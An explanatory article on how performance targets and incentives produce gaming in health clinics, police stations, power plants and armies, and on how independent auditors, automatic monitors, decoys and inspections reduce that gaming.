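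Suppose a clinic reports 40 births at $5 each, 100 vaccinated children at $1 and 500 growth checks at $0.20, which comes to $400. The auditors find only 38 births in the register, so the claim falls to $390. The clinic's quality score is 80%. Rwanda uses this score to reduce the payment, while Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo use it to add a bonus, as *Performance-based Incentives to Improve Health Status of Mothers and Newborns* explains. With a maximum bonus of 25%, the two methods give:

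Payment if quality reduces the claim = $390 × 80% = $312

Payment if quality adds a bonus = $390 × (1 + 25% × 80%) = $468

At the same prices, if the clinic raises its quality score by ten points, it earns another $39 under the first method, four times the $9.75 it earns under the second. But it earns less for an extra birth under the first method, $4 instead of $6.

The clinic decides how to spend the money, within limits, and much of it goes to staff. Some schemes pay for reaching targets instead of a price per patient. *Identifying the active ingredients in payment for performance programmes* describes a Tanzanian programme in which clinics had to reach a set level of coverage or improve by a set amount, and staff shared 75% of the reward. Paying per patient avoids a cutoff like the one in the ambulance target, which gave crews no reason to hurry after eight minutes.

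### Rwanda's trial

Basinga and colleagues followed 166 Rwandan clinics. Eighty joined the scheme in 2006, and the other 86 waited almost two years. Meanwhile, the government raised the waiting clinics' budgets by the average amount the first group was earning from the scheme, so the researchers could separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the extra money. Both groups spent about three-quarters of the extra money on staff pay.

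The researchers interviewed patients and households to measure the results, so clinics could not inflate them by inventing patients. The table shows how much more each outcome improved in areas with incentives than in areas without them.

| Outcome | Price per case | Starting level with incentives | Effect of the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in a clinic | $4.59 | 35% | +8 points |
| Recent check-up, child under 2 | $0.18 | 21% | +12 points |
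| Recent check-up, child aged 2 to 4 | $0.18 | 8% | +11 points |
| Tetanus vaccine in pregnancy | $0.46 | 71% | +5 points (borderline) |
| Four or more prenatal visits | $0.37 | 18% | none detected |
| Full vaccination, child aged 1 | $0.92 | 68% | none detected |

Basinga and colleagues conclude that clinics responded most where the work paid well and was easy. Check-ups fit this pattern because a clinic earned another $1.83 for each malnourished child it found and referred to hospital, and almost half of Rwandan children were stunted. Getting a woman to come for four prenatal visits was harder, because most women first came in the fifth or sixth month of pregnancy. Vaccination was already rising across the country because of a national campaign.

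The government redrew district boundaries just before the trial began, so the researchers had to switch eight districts between the groups. Check-ups for young children were among the outcomes that improved most, but the two groups started at different levels. Only 8% of children aged 2 to 4 in the incentive areas had had a recent check-up, compared with 14% in the other group, so part of the incentive areas' 11-point gain may have been catching up. The result for births is more secure, since both groups started at about 35%.

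There is some evidence that children's health improved too. In *Using Performance Incentives to Improve Health Outcomes*, Gertler and Vermeersch (2012) found that the incentives increased babies' weight for their age and the height of children aged 2 to 4. They also found that the gap between what staff knew they should do and what they did narrowed by 20%. These findings are better evidence of what incentives can do than Rwanda's overall progress in health, because the country also expanded health insurance and promoted births in clinics in the same year (*Drivers of improved health sector performance in Rwanda*).

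### What happened elsewhere

Rwanda's results encouraged many other countries to try the approach, but their results were less impressive. In 2021 Karin Diaconu and colleagues reviewed 59 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found mixed effects and mostly weak evidence, and concluded that results depended on how a scheme was designed, how much extra money it brought and what support came with it.

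A year later, the World Bank published *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, in which De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues used a meta-analysis to compare payments to clinics with vouchers and cash payments for patients. On average, these programmes raised the use of services by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Payments to clinics increased births in clinics, the use of modern contraception, and the vaccination of mothers and children, but had no clear effect on antenatal or postnatal visits. Cash for patients did more to increase antenatal visits, perhaps because the woman decides whether to go.

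The synthesis found few improvements in the quality of treatment, in large part because clinics lack equipment and training. In five African countries, staff carried out only about 50% to 60% of the essential steps in an antenatal visit, and they had the knowledge and equipment to do at most a third of the steps they missed. If staff complete 55% of the steps, an incentive that made them do everything they could would raise that to at most 70%, and the remaining steps would require more supplies or training. Raising the stakes is less useful when honest work can improve results only to a limited extent.

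Clinics in the schemes became better equipped. But in Cameroon and Nigeria, staff more often skipped some steps they had the means to do, possibly because the new equipment made more steps possible.

### The same money without conditions

The trial in Cameroon tested which part of the package matters. De Walque, Robyn and colleagues (2017), in *Looking into the Performance-Based Financing Black Box*, randomly divided clinics into four groups. The first got the full scheme. The second got the same funding, supervision and freedom to spend, but its payments did not depend on results. The third got only the supervision, and the fourth carried on as before.

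Supervision alone achieved little. Clinic registers recorded more contraception, tetanus vaccination and HIV testing in both groups that got money, and the researchers often could not distinguish the two groups' results. The incentive most clearly improved child vaccination. In household surveys, the share of one-year-olds with all their vaccines rose by 16 percentage points more in the incentive group than in the group that carried on as before, and unconditional money brought no such gain. However, clinics with unconditional money did better than those with incentives on births with a skilled attendant. Neither kind of funding reduced stunting, though the scheme did not start paying for nutrition services until 2015.

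The comparison may slightly understate how well the incentives worked. The two groups received the same total funding, but in one region the incentive clinics served about three times as many people, so they had much less money per person.

A larger trial in Nigeria, covering more than nine million people, was a harder test of the incentives. *Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) compared districts that had incentives with districts whose clinics got half as much money with no conditions attached. Clinics in both groups controlled their own bank accounts, received extra supervision and had local people on their management committees. The 2017 levels in the table are the 2014 levels plus the reported changes.

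| Share of mothers, women or children | Incentives, 2014 → 2017 | Half the money, no conditions, 2014 → 2017 | Estimated effect of incentives and extra money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in a clinic | 48% → 66% | 54% → 62% | +10 points |
| Third dose of a five-in-one vaccine | 48% → 60% | 33% → 52% | −6 points (borderline) |
| Child sleeps under a bed net | 47% → 62% | 43% → 62% | −6 points (borderline) |
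| Modern contraception | 18% → 28% | 16% → 24% | no clear difference |
| Four or more antenatal visits | 52% → 55% | 52% → 57% | no clear difference |

Khanna and colleagues compare how much each group improved, and by that measure the incentives did clearly better only on births. But on births, vaccination and bed nets, whichever group started lower gained more, so catching up may explain part of the differences. Because the districts were assigned at random, the two groups can also be compared directly in 2017. The incentive districts were then ahead by about 4 points on births and 7 points on vaccination, and level on bed nets. The effect on births may therefore be smaller than the headline figure, and the incentives probably did not harm vaccination.

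The programme with incentives cost $3.49 per person a year, and the one without cost $1.74. In a district with 100,000 people and 4,000 births a year, the incentives would cost an extra $175,000 a year. If they moved 10% of births into clinics, each of those 400 additional clinic births would cost about $440. If the true effect is 3.5 percentage points, each would cost $1,250. A Nigerian clinic might earn only roughly $12 for a birth, but the scheme also paid for births that would have happened in clinics anyway and for many other services. Some of the money brought other benefits, such as better delivery equipment, but the incentives added almost no clinic births among the poorest fifth of households.

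Sato and Belel (2020), in *Effect of performance-based financing on health service delivery*, reached a more favourable conclusion about one of the three Nigerian states. Using the clinics' own monthly reports, they found that incentives increased most services, including antenatal visits. These reports may look better than the household surveys because clinics made false entries, because clinics that were paid for each entry kept more careful records, or because the states really differed.

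The best recent evidence for incentives comes from a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Shapira, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of performance-based financing on health system performance*, compared 30 health zones that had incentives with 28 whose clinics got the same amount of money without conditions. After about four to five years, the incentive zones scored an average of 3 points higher on the use of services and 5 points higher on the quality of treatment. However, their clinics also had quality inspections, checks on their reports, and new tools for planning and staff appraisal. The trial shows that the whole package worked better than unconditional grants, but some of the gain may have come from better management rather than the payments.

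The World Bank synthesis pooled data from Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, which had all tried both payment for results and unconditional money. Payment for results did better only on births in clinics. The pooled result is more reliable than any one country's list of successes, because a trial that tests many services will usually show a few differences by chance.

In a trial in Zambia, clinics whose funding did not depend on results were meant to get about as much money as clinics paid for results, but could spend it only on running costs, according to *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia*. The clinics paid for results could use up to 60% of their rewards for staff bonuses. Khanna and colleagues cite evidence from this trial that funding that does not depend on results may be better value, because nobody has to count and verify each service.

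### Phantom patients

Some schemes also trace patients, because comparing a clinic's reports with its registers can't reveal invented patients who appear in both. Rwanda's health ministry interviewed about 1,000 patients in 2008 and found that less than 5% of reporting was false. In Cameroon, investigators confirmed more than 80% of reported patients in most quarters, and more than 85% in the final year.

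Some of the patients in Cameroon who could not be confirmed, up to a fifth of the total, may have been real. People may forget a visit or deny it, and almost half of the women in the household survey said their husbands opposed family planning, which could be a reason to hide a visit. The same checks covered clinics whose payments did not depend on results, so comparing confirmation rates between the groups would help show how much false reporting the incentives caused.

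Cameroon punished clinics with high error rates. If errors in a service passed a limit of 10% to 15%, the clinic got nothing for that service and lost a quarter of its payment for the others. Suppose a clinic has earned $150 for 30 real births and $200 for other services, then invents ten more births, worth $50. If investigators catch it, it loses all the money for births and a quarter of the $200, which leaves $150 instead of the $350 it had honestly earned. The clinic risks $200 to gain $50, so cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below 20%. Smaller frauds that stay under the limit carry less risk.

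A clinic can also earn money from real patients by giving them care they don't need. The World Bank synthesis found that staff in several countries gave pregnant women tetanus vaccines without checking whether the women had already received one. If a scheme pays for each vaccine, the register will be accurate and the patient will confirm the visit, even if the vaccine did no good. The synthesis reports limited evidence that incentives increase unnecessary treatment.

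Checking clinics' reported results is expensive. By one estimate in the synthesis, verification by outside agencies can take up to a third of a scheme's administrative costs. If administration takes 30% of the budget, verification takes up to 10%. In Rwanda, administration as a whole cost about $0.30 per person, or 0.8% of the country's health spending. Schemes can save money by using computer models to choose which clinics to inspect. De Walque and Kandpal warn that verification also creates opportunities for collusion, since clinics have a reason to win over inspectors.

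### Reform or donor fashion?

Critics have called performance-based financing a "donor-driven fad" that spread one model across very different health systems. Supporters reply that it changed how governments fund clinics, giving them money they could spend and had to account for instead of making them wait for supplies from the ministry. They also stress that local officials adapted the schemes. By about 2020, Rwanda, Cameroon and Burundi had made the approach national policy, according to *Evidence on result-based financing in maternal and child health*.

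In the trials, giving clinics money and control over it often helped, as supporters of paying for results say. But clinics in Cameroon and Nigeria that received unconditional money also had that control, and they did about as well on most services as clinics paid for results. Supporters can still argue that donors would have sent clinics less money without a visible link to results, and De Walque and colleagues accept in their World Bank synthesis that this link probably attracted funding.

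Critics also fear that bonuses crowd out health workers' own motivation. De Walque and Kandpal report that pooled data from six countries showed no significant effect, good or bad, on motivation, satisfaction or well-being. Motivation fell sharply in an earlier pilot in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but a mistake in running that scheme had also cut staff pay by 42%.

De Walque and Kandpal recommend dropping performance pay as the standard approach, while giving clinics their own budgets and keeping the public reporting. They work at the World Bank, which paid for many of these schemes, so they had little obvious reason to play down the benefits. Khanna and colleagues suggest keeping payments for a few services that staff can influence, such as births.

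Cuts in foreign aid have made the choice more urgent. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and Britain announced a cut to its aid budget. A government that has to replace donors' money could save on verification by switching to unconditional grants. Ending the payments altogether would be riskier, because clinics would lose their budgets and staff would lose part of their income. After the pay cut in the Congolese pilot, more health workers left their jobs.

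## Do higher stakes tip the balance toward gaming?

Gaming was a much bigger problem at Wells Fargo, where bankers could lose their jobs over a bad month, than in Rwanda, where a clinic stood to lose a few dollars per birth. Higher stakes may encourage gaming, but they also make people work harder, so the balance depends on whether the gaming or the real work grows faster.

Suppose a small bonus leads a road-repair team to report 20 more potholes filled each month, of which 16 are real. The council doubles the bonus, and the reported gain rises to 27, of which 20 are real. The real share has dropped from 80% to 74%, but more than half of the latest increase is still genuine:

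Real share of the extra gain = (20 − 16) ÷ (27 − 20) = 57%

Higher stakes tip the balance toward gaming if a smaller share of the extra gain is real than of the gain so far, as is the case here. The larger bonus may still be worth paying. Critics of targets often make the stronger claim that extra pressure produces no real improvement. To test either claim, researchers need stakes that differ between places or change over time, as well as independent evidence of what really happened, and few studies have both.

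### Pressure and checking in Lahore

In Lahore, Pakistan, a crime enters the official figures only when the police register it, and without registration there can be no investigation, arrest or trial. The law requires officers to register serious crimes, but in practice the head of each station decides. In a 2016 survey, only 7% of people who reported a crime said the police had registered it. Provincial politicians judge the police by the number of registered crimes, and those in the governing party can get an uncooperative police chief transferred to an undesirable post.

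Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny (2021), in *The unintended consequences of accountability*, studied political pressure on the police using a 2018 election that changed the governing party. They reasoned that politicians press the police harder where the governing party is strong, so the election raised the pressure on some of the city's 83 stations and lowered it on others. They estimated that a station would register 36% fewer crimes if its area went from no support for the governing party to complete support. The average swing was 16 percentage points, so the typical effect was about 6%.

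A drop in the share of reports that police registered is enough on its own to explain the 6% fall in registered crimes. A new database included all the reports that citizens had brought to the front desk, even those the police never registered. Officers had left 74% of violent crimes and 67% of non-violent ones unregistered. After an average swing toward the governing party, they were 2.2 percentage points less likely to register a given report, a relative fall of 7%. One version of the analysis also found fewer reports reaching the front desk, so a small real fall in crime remains possible.

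If policing had improved, stations would probably have had more officers or responded faster, but Ahmed and colleagues found no change in either. The average response time was 43 hours, and their margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about two hours.

Meanwhile, reports of minor property crime fell and reports of lost property rose. If staff record a mugging as a lost wallet and identity card, the victim can still replace the card, but the police don't have to investigate and the crime figures don't go up. Civilian receptionists outside the police hierarchy were supposed to make these entries, so they may have been less independent of the officers than the reformers intended.

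The study's main weakness is that it infers pressure from votes. The effect came mostly from officers promoted under the government then in power. Perhaps they owed the politicians most, or had earned promotion by keeping the figures low. But officers with powerful friends might also feel free to ignore the public, in which case the problem would be too little accountability. The steady response times are some evidence against general laziness.

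The database also made it easier for superiors to see what officers did. Previously, a uniformed clerk whose career depended partly on the station head wrote complaints in a paper logbook, which senior officers could read only by visiting the station. With the database, the receptionist typed in the complaint, the citizen got a tracking number, and senior officers could look up any case on a screen. Stations adopted it at different times between 2017 and 2019. Registered crimes had been flat before adoption and rose by about a third afterwards.

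The database also seems to have weakened the effect of political pressure, which was less than half as large six months after a station adopted it. This estimate is imprecise, and chance could produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Both the harm from pressure and the benefit of the database were greater in poorer neighbourhoods, perhaps because richer residents can push the police to act on their behalf.

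Better records did not stop police from turning away legitimate complaints. Dawn's *Lahore police turned down 16,000 legit complaints in 10 months* (2021) reported that police had belatedly registered more than 16,000 old complaints that year. In *Delays and denials* (Zia, 2025), people who had tried to report crimes still contradicted the police's claim that registration was hassle-free.

### Tougher limits on Chinese power plants

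In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants. The maximum concentration allowed in chimney gases fell by half in most regions and by seven-eighths in the most polluted and populous ones. Monitors in the chimneys sent hourly readings to the government, and a NASA satellite measured the gas in the air above. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the monitor and satellite readings for plants with few other power plants nearby.

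| Region | Limit before and after (mg per cubic metre) | Change in plants' readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 → 200 | −33% | −21% |
| Toughest limits | 400 → 50 | −51% | about zero |

These figures are log points, which somewhat overstate large percentage falls. In ordinary regions, satellite data showed about 64% of the reported cut, and pollution from other power plants may explain much of the gap. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, both the reported and satellite data showed a fall of 27%. Tighter rules therefore produced large and mostly real cuts where plants could reasonably meet them.

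If the satellite had again confirmed 64% of the reported cut where the limits were toughest, it would have recorded a fall of about 33%. A fall that large is outside its margin of error, which is roughly 20 points either way. But the comparison uses only 190 monthly observations, and the reported cut is so uncertain that it could have been as small as 4%, so the mismatch is suggestive but not conclusive.

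Other evidence points to gaming. Plants in regions with the toughest limits sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying their pollution controls were not working properly, and then returned with much better readings. Plants in ordinary regions showed little change after such gaps. The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for breaking the limit, so a manager who could not comply had a financial reason to cheat. Plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case the readings would be accurate but the air would be no cleaner.

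However, many plants openly reported missing the limit. In the regions with the toughest limits, the share of hours in which plants reported complying fell from 100% to around 50% when the new standard took effect, and nearly half the plants there were still not complying in June 2016. The plants that failed to comply tended to have smaller, older boilers, which are harder to clean up. The study can't separate the effect of a harder target from the effect of more pressure to meet it, because the same regions had both.

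### Ceilings on accidental deaths

In 2004, China set yearly "death ceilings" for its provincial officials, covering several types of accident, and made promotion harder for those who exceeded them. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) that reported deaths were often just under the ceiling and rarely just over it. Officials can improve road or mine safety, but they can hardly control the number of fatal accidents precisely enough to produce such a sharp break, so they probably manipulated some of the figures.

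Some provinces raised the stakes further with "no safety, no promotion" rules for city officials, and reported deaths fell more there. But without an independent count of deaths, nobody can tell how much of the additional fall was real. The study is good evidence that officials gamed the ceilings, but weaker evidence on whether higher stakes reduced the share of the fall that was real.

A province with more deaths one year got a higher ceiling the next, so Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials reported extra deaths, much as Soviet factory directors held back output to keep the next year's target low. They found no sign of it. The immediate risk to an official's career may have outweighed the benefit of an easier ceiling later.

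### Soldiers rewarded for kills

The most extreme case comes from Colombia. After Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002, the army stepped up its war against left-wing guerrillas and rewarded soldiers for kills with holidays, medals, promotions and sometimes money. A secret directive in 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. Total payments for killing ordinary fighters had no limit, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards. Soldiers across the country murdered civilians and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives".

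*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) used records that a Jesuit research centre had compiled from clergy and the press. The averages in the table come from that paper, and the last column is the number of guerrillas and paramilitaries killed divided by the total deaths in the row.

| Period | Guerrillas and paramilitaries killed, per municipality per year | Civilians killed as false positives | Real share |
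|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 1.27 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 2003–2008, with strong rewards | 0.87 | 0.21 | 81% |
| 2009–2010 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 96% |

The army nearly tripled in size during the decade, but false positives rose about ninefold, so extra soldiers alone cannot explain the increase. Killings of real fighters fell by almost a third, partly because the guerrillas had retreated to more remote areas. Soldiers faced growing pressure to produce bodies while the enemy became harder to find.

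The true share of false positives was much higher than the table suggests. The research centre identified 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, whereas the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), the court created by the 2016 peace agreement, counted at least 6,402 between 2002 and 2008. If the centre missed victims at the same rate throughout, at most about half of the combat kills reported from 2003 to 2008 were real. In some places the share was lower still. JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 deaths that army units on the Caribbean coast had reported as military successes, and found that 604 (76%) were unlawful.

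On 28 April 2026 the court raised its national count to 7,837, as Dorado Suaza (2026) reported in *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*. The figure covers 1990 to 2016, so it includes murders from before and after the years of strong rewards. Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives* attributes the increase to the longer period and the court's comparison of several databases. The court's president expects the number to rise further, according to Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military*.

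Acemoglu and colleagues also compared officers who had more to gain with those who had less. The army's growth left it short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. Promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, and a high body count could earn a colonel that promotion. When rewards were strong, false positives rose more where colonels commanded and where courts were weak. Killings of real fighters did not rise correspondingly where courts were weak, which is evidence that the extra civilian deaths were deliberate rather than accidents of heavier fighting.

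These differences were modest. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have reduced false positives by about 6 or 7%, and bringing every court up to the standard of the best would have reduced them by about 10%. Most of the increase happened nationwide. The researchers do not claim to have proved causation, and the army ended the rewards amid a public scandal, dismissals and new investigations, so the stakes fell and checking improved at the same time. But false positives fell sharply after 2008 even though colonels were commanding more brigades, so the colonels' inexperience is unlikely to have been the main cause.

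### Teachers with cameras

Stronger incentives have also produced real improvement with little sign of gaming. *Incentives Work* (2012), by Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan, describes an experiment in one-teacher schools in rural India. Teachers in half the schools received a camera with a tamper-proof date and time, and had a pupil photograph them with the class at the start and end of each day. Their monthly pay ranged from 500 to about 1,300 rupees, depending on how many days they attended. Teachers in the other schools received a fixed 1,000 rupees.

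The rewarded measure improved, and so did attendance when researchers visited both groups of schools without warning. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Those who were present were equally likely to be teaching in both groups, and pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests after a year.

The cameras and the new pay arrived at the same time, but the pay formula helps to separate their effects. A teacher earned the same minimum for attending any number of days up to ten in a month, and 50 rupees more for each day after that. Someone who had attended only five days with three left in the month could not earn any more by turning up. Such teachers came to school more often once the next month began and attendance counted toward pay again. The cameras were there in both months, so the money itself made a difference.

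A related scheme for nurses failed. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster describe how Indian nurses had to stamp a time clock and faced pay cuts for absence. Attendance rose at first, but the gain had disappeared by sixteen months because local health officials excused more and more of the absences the clocks recorded and no longer enforced the pay cuts.

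### When more pressure backfires

The Indian teachers could easily earn more without cheating, because they had been absent about two days in five and turning up was simpler than fooling the camera. In the earlier incentive model, once people run out of honest ways to improve, higher stakes only increase gaming. Colombian soldiers were close to that point. They had fewer guerrillas within reach, no limit on rewards and little fear of the courts.

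A target that is out of reach adds a different problem, because people get no credit for getting close. Suppose a road-repair team fills 60% of potholes on time and could honestly reach 85%, but the target is 90%. The team won't bother trying for a small bonus, but it will cheat to get a large one, and how much it cheats depends on the checks. If auditors catch most false entries, the team will work up to 85% and fake the last five points, so 25 of the 30 points it gains are real. If nobody checks, it can fake all 30. Wells Fargo's bankers had sales goals like this and many easy ways to fake a sale. Texas schools trying to escape the bottom rating, by contrast, could often do so by teaching better, and their pupils later earned more.

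Weak checking therefore does the most damage, because it can make gaming the easier choice even when honest improvement is possible. Lahore's police could have registered more of the crimes people reported, but they began to do so only when their superiors could see the reports. A check that is good enough at low stakes may also fail at high ones, because people then have more to gain from weakening it. In Colombia, complaints against court officials grew as a share of all complaints about public servants in areas where colonels commanded more of the brigades, and there is evidence that some officers worked to corrupt or obstruct the courts.

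## What keeps gaming low?

Companies can influence the people who check them. They hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

### Who pays the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

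*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the colleges'.

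The colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

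Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

Actual pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories with the new arrangement. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group influence this estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator often threatened to close factories far over the limit, or cut off their power, but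 rarely did so to those slightly over it.

In the official reports, however, these factories looked dirtier than the others, because their auditors reported 15 percentage points fewer readings within the limits.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They could not test each part of the package separately, but the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Factories still knew when the auditor was coming and could run cleaner that day. Over a longer period, auditors might start colluding with the people who re-check them. Economists who study the verification of clinics worry about the same risk.

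### Automatic recording

Another approach is to stop people from recording the figures they are judged on. According to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), Chinese local governments used to report their own progress against the central government's air pollution targets. The central government then introduced monitors that recorded pollution automatically, starting on different days in different cities.

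Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the figures just before and just after each switch to automated monitoring. Automating the monitoring does not make a city's air dirtier, so a jump in the figures measures how much pollution officials had been hiding. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. A city that had reported 100 units would now report 135, so its old figures had left out about 26% of the pollution (35 ÷ 135). In an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air.

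The false figures had probably harmed residents. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that they had been buying too little protection.

The jump shows how misleading the old figures were, but not whether the air later improved. Automatic monitors also don't remove the motive for gaming. China's coal power plants had monitors in their chimneys, and some plants under the toughest limits stopped reporting for weeks at a time. Somebody has to buy and maintain the equipment, and it is useful only for things a sensor can detect. In Lahore, the police database still depended on a receptionist typing in each complaint.

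### Decoys

Someone posing as a victim can detect that a police officer turns victims away, which a sensor cannot do. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, as in Lahore, a police station looked better if it registered fewer crimes. For *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (2021), Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues sent people to about 150 stations to report invented crimes, mostly petty ones such as phone or bicycle theft. Officers learned after each visit that it had been a test. The researchers randomized the order of the visits so they could compare stations that had already been tested more often with those tested less often.

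Officers were willing to register 48% of the invented crimes on the first visit to the comparison stations. After five earlier visits, it was close to 75%. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the paper also gives an increase of 22% per visit, which would take the rate above 100% after five. The improvement did not require punishment, since the researchers had told officers that their superiors would not see the results.

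Officers do not seem to have simply become better at spotting decoys. The decoys thought officers might have suspected them on about 18% of visits, and this share did not grow over time. It is less clear whether real victims benefited, because the household survey included only 62 men of similar age to the decoys who had reported similar crimes.

Two of the other reforms in the same trial depended on station chiefs, who carried them out badly, though the paperwork didn't show it. Some stations were supposed to have local volunteers observe their work. Many of these stations kept visitors' books, which were usually full, but the handwriting was suspiciously consistent. Researchers who came at the advertised times found an observer only about 10% of the time. Most stations in another group reported giving staff a regular day off, but by the end of the trial their constables had gone as long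 without one as constables elsewhere.

Decoys seem to be cheap. Banerjee and colleagues say their most expensive reform was staff training, at about $23,000, which implies that the 788 decoy visits cost less than $30 each. Yet the police expanded only the training after the trial. Decoys also test only what happens at the front desk, so they can't detect an officer who registers a crime and then does nothing about it.

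Some kinds of oversight discourage work. Banerjee and colleagues cite Canice Prendergast, who argued that Los Angeles police put much less effort into fighting crime after they came under outside oversight. Criminals know best when officers have stopped trying, but they are the least likely to complain. Decoys avoid this problem when they test whether officers do work they should be doing, such as registering a theft.

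### Repeated inspection

Inspectors in England and Wales check police records against what the public reported, for example by listening to recordings of calls. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by the national police inspectorate, HMIC, estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes people reported, or more than 800,000 a year. This included 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences. Inspectors also reviewed crimes that forces had recorded and later cancelled, and found that about a fifth of the cancellations were wrong.

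The inspectors looked for deliberate manipulation but found little firm evidence of it. They mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, although some forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past. The 19% therefore measures unreliable recording, and gaming accounts for an unknown part of it.

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, has since examined and graded each force individually. According to its 2025 report, *How effectively do the police record crime?*, forces recorded 80.5% of reported crime in 2014, 89.7% in the inspections of 2016–20 and 92.9% in those of 2021–22. The latest figure is 94.8%, but it is not fully comparable with the earlier ones because the Home Office changed the rules in 2023. If a victim reports stalking or harassment together with another offence by the same person, police now usually record only one crime. Even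 at 94.8%, forces failed to record about 285,000 crimes in a year.

Inspection probably explains much of the improvement in crime recording. All nine forces interviewed for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* said that it had been instrumental in improving their recording, and several had overhauled their systems afterwards. But forces had also become less driven by targets, which gave officers less reason to leave crimes out. Every force was inspected, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without inspection.

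Inspectors visit each force only every three to five years, and standards can slip in between. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections. Forces therefore also need their own checks. Many now separate the staff who record crimes from those who monitor performance, and some have a central unit that reviews each record, similar to the one that police in Washington, D.C., closed.

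The inspections have also led to some over-recording. HMICFRS found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been in the figures, sometimes because staff had recorded an incident just in case. This often happened in forces that were trying hard to improve their recording. In a separate sample of incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour aimed at a particular person, inspectors found that forces had recorded only 52% of the crimes. A force could therefore do well on the main accuracy figure and still fail to record crimes against many of these victims.

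### Changing the measure or the reward

The remaining safeguards change what people aim for. There is less evidence for them, and much of it comes from cases where several things changed at once.

Using several measures can reduce gaming. A council that counts cleared drains as well as filled potholes gives its road crew less reason to neglect the drains. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study by Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson, which found that police departments put less effort into other work when they gained financially from drug seizures. Measuring the other work might have reduced that problem. But people can game the extra measures too. When Wells Fargo tied more pay to the share of new accounts that customers had funded, some bankers themselves moved money into the accounts. An extra measure is more useful if someone other than the people being measured records it.

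**Vague or changing measures.** A measure is harder to game when people don't know what it will be. Suppose the council will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide whether to count only potholes or only drains, and will pay double the normal rate for whichever it counts. A crew that spent all its time on potholes would get either twice the normal bonus or nothing. A crew that split its time equally would get the normal bonus either way, so a crew that dislikes risk will look after both.

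But if the council keeps the normal rate, each job earns half as much on average, so the crew has less reason to do either. Even at double the rate, a crew that dislikes risk may work less, because it can't be sure an extra hour on potholes will count. Vague measures also make it harder for honest staff to plan, and people may reasonably resent losing pay under a rule they couldn't have known.

Changing a measure without notice can expose past gaming, but the effect wears off. In the American school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, maths scores fell when a new test came in but recovered within three years. Frequent changes also make it hard to follow a trend, as the new crime-recording rules did. Gujarat's approach seems better, because the auditors knew what to measure but not which readings the colleges would check.

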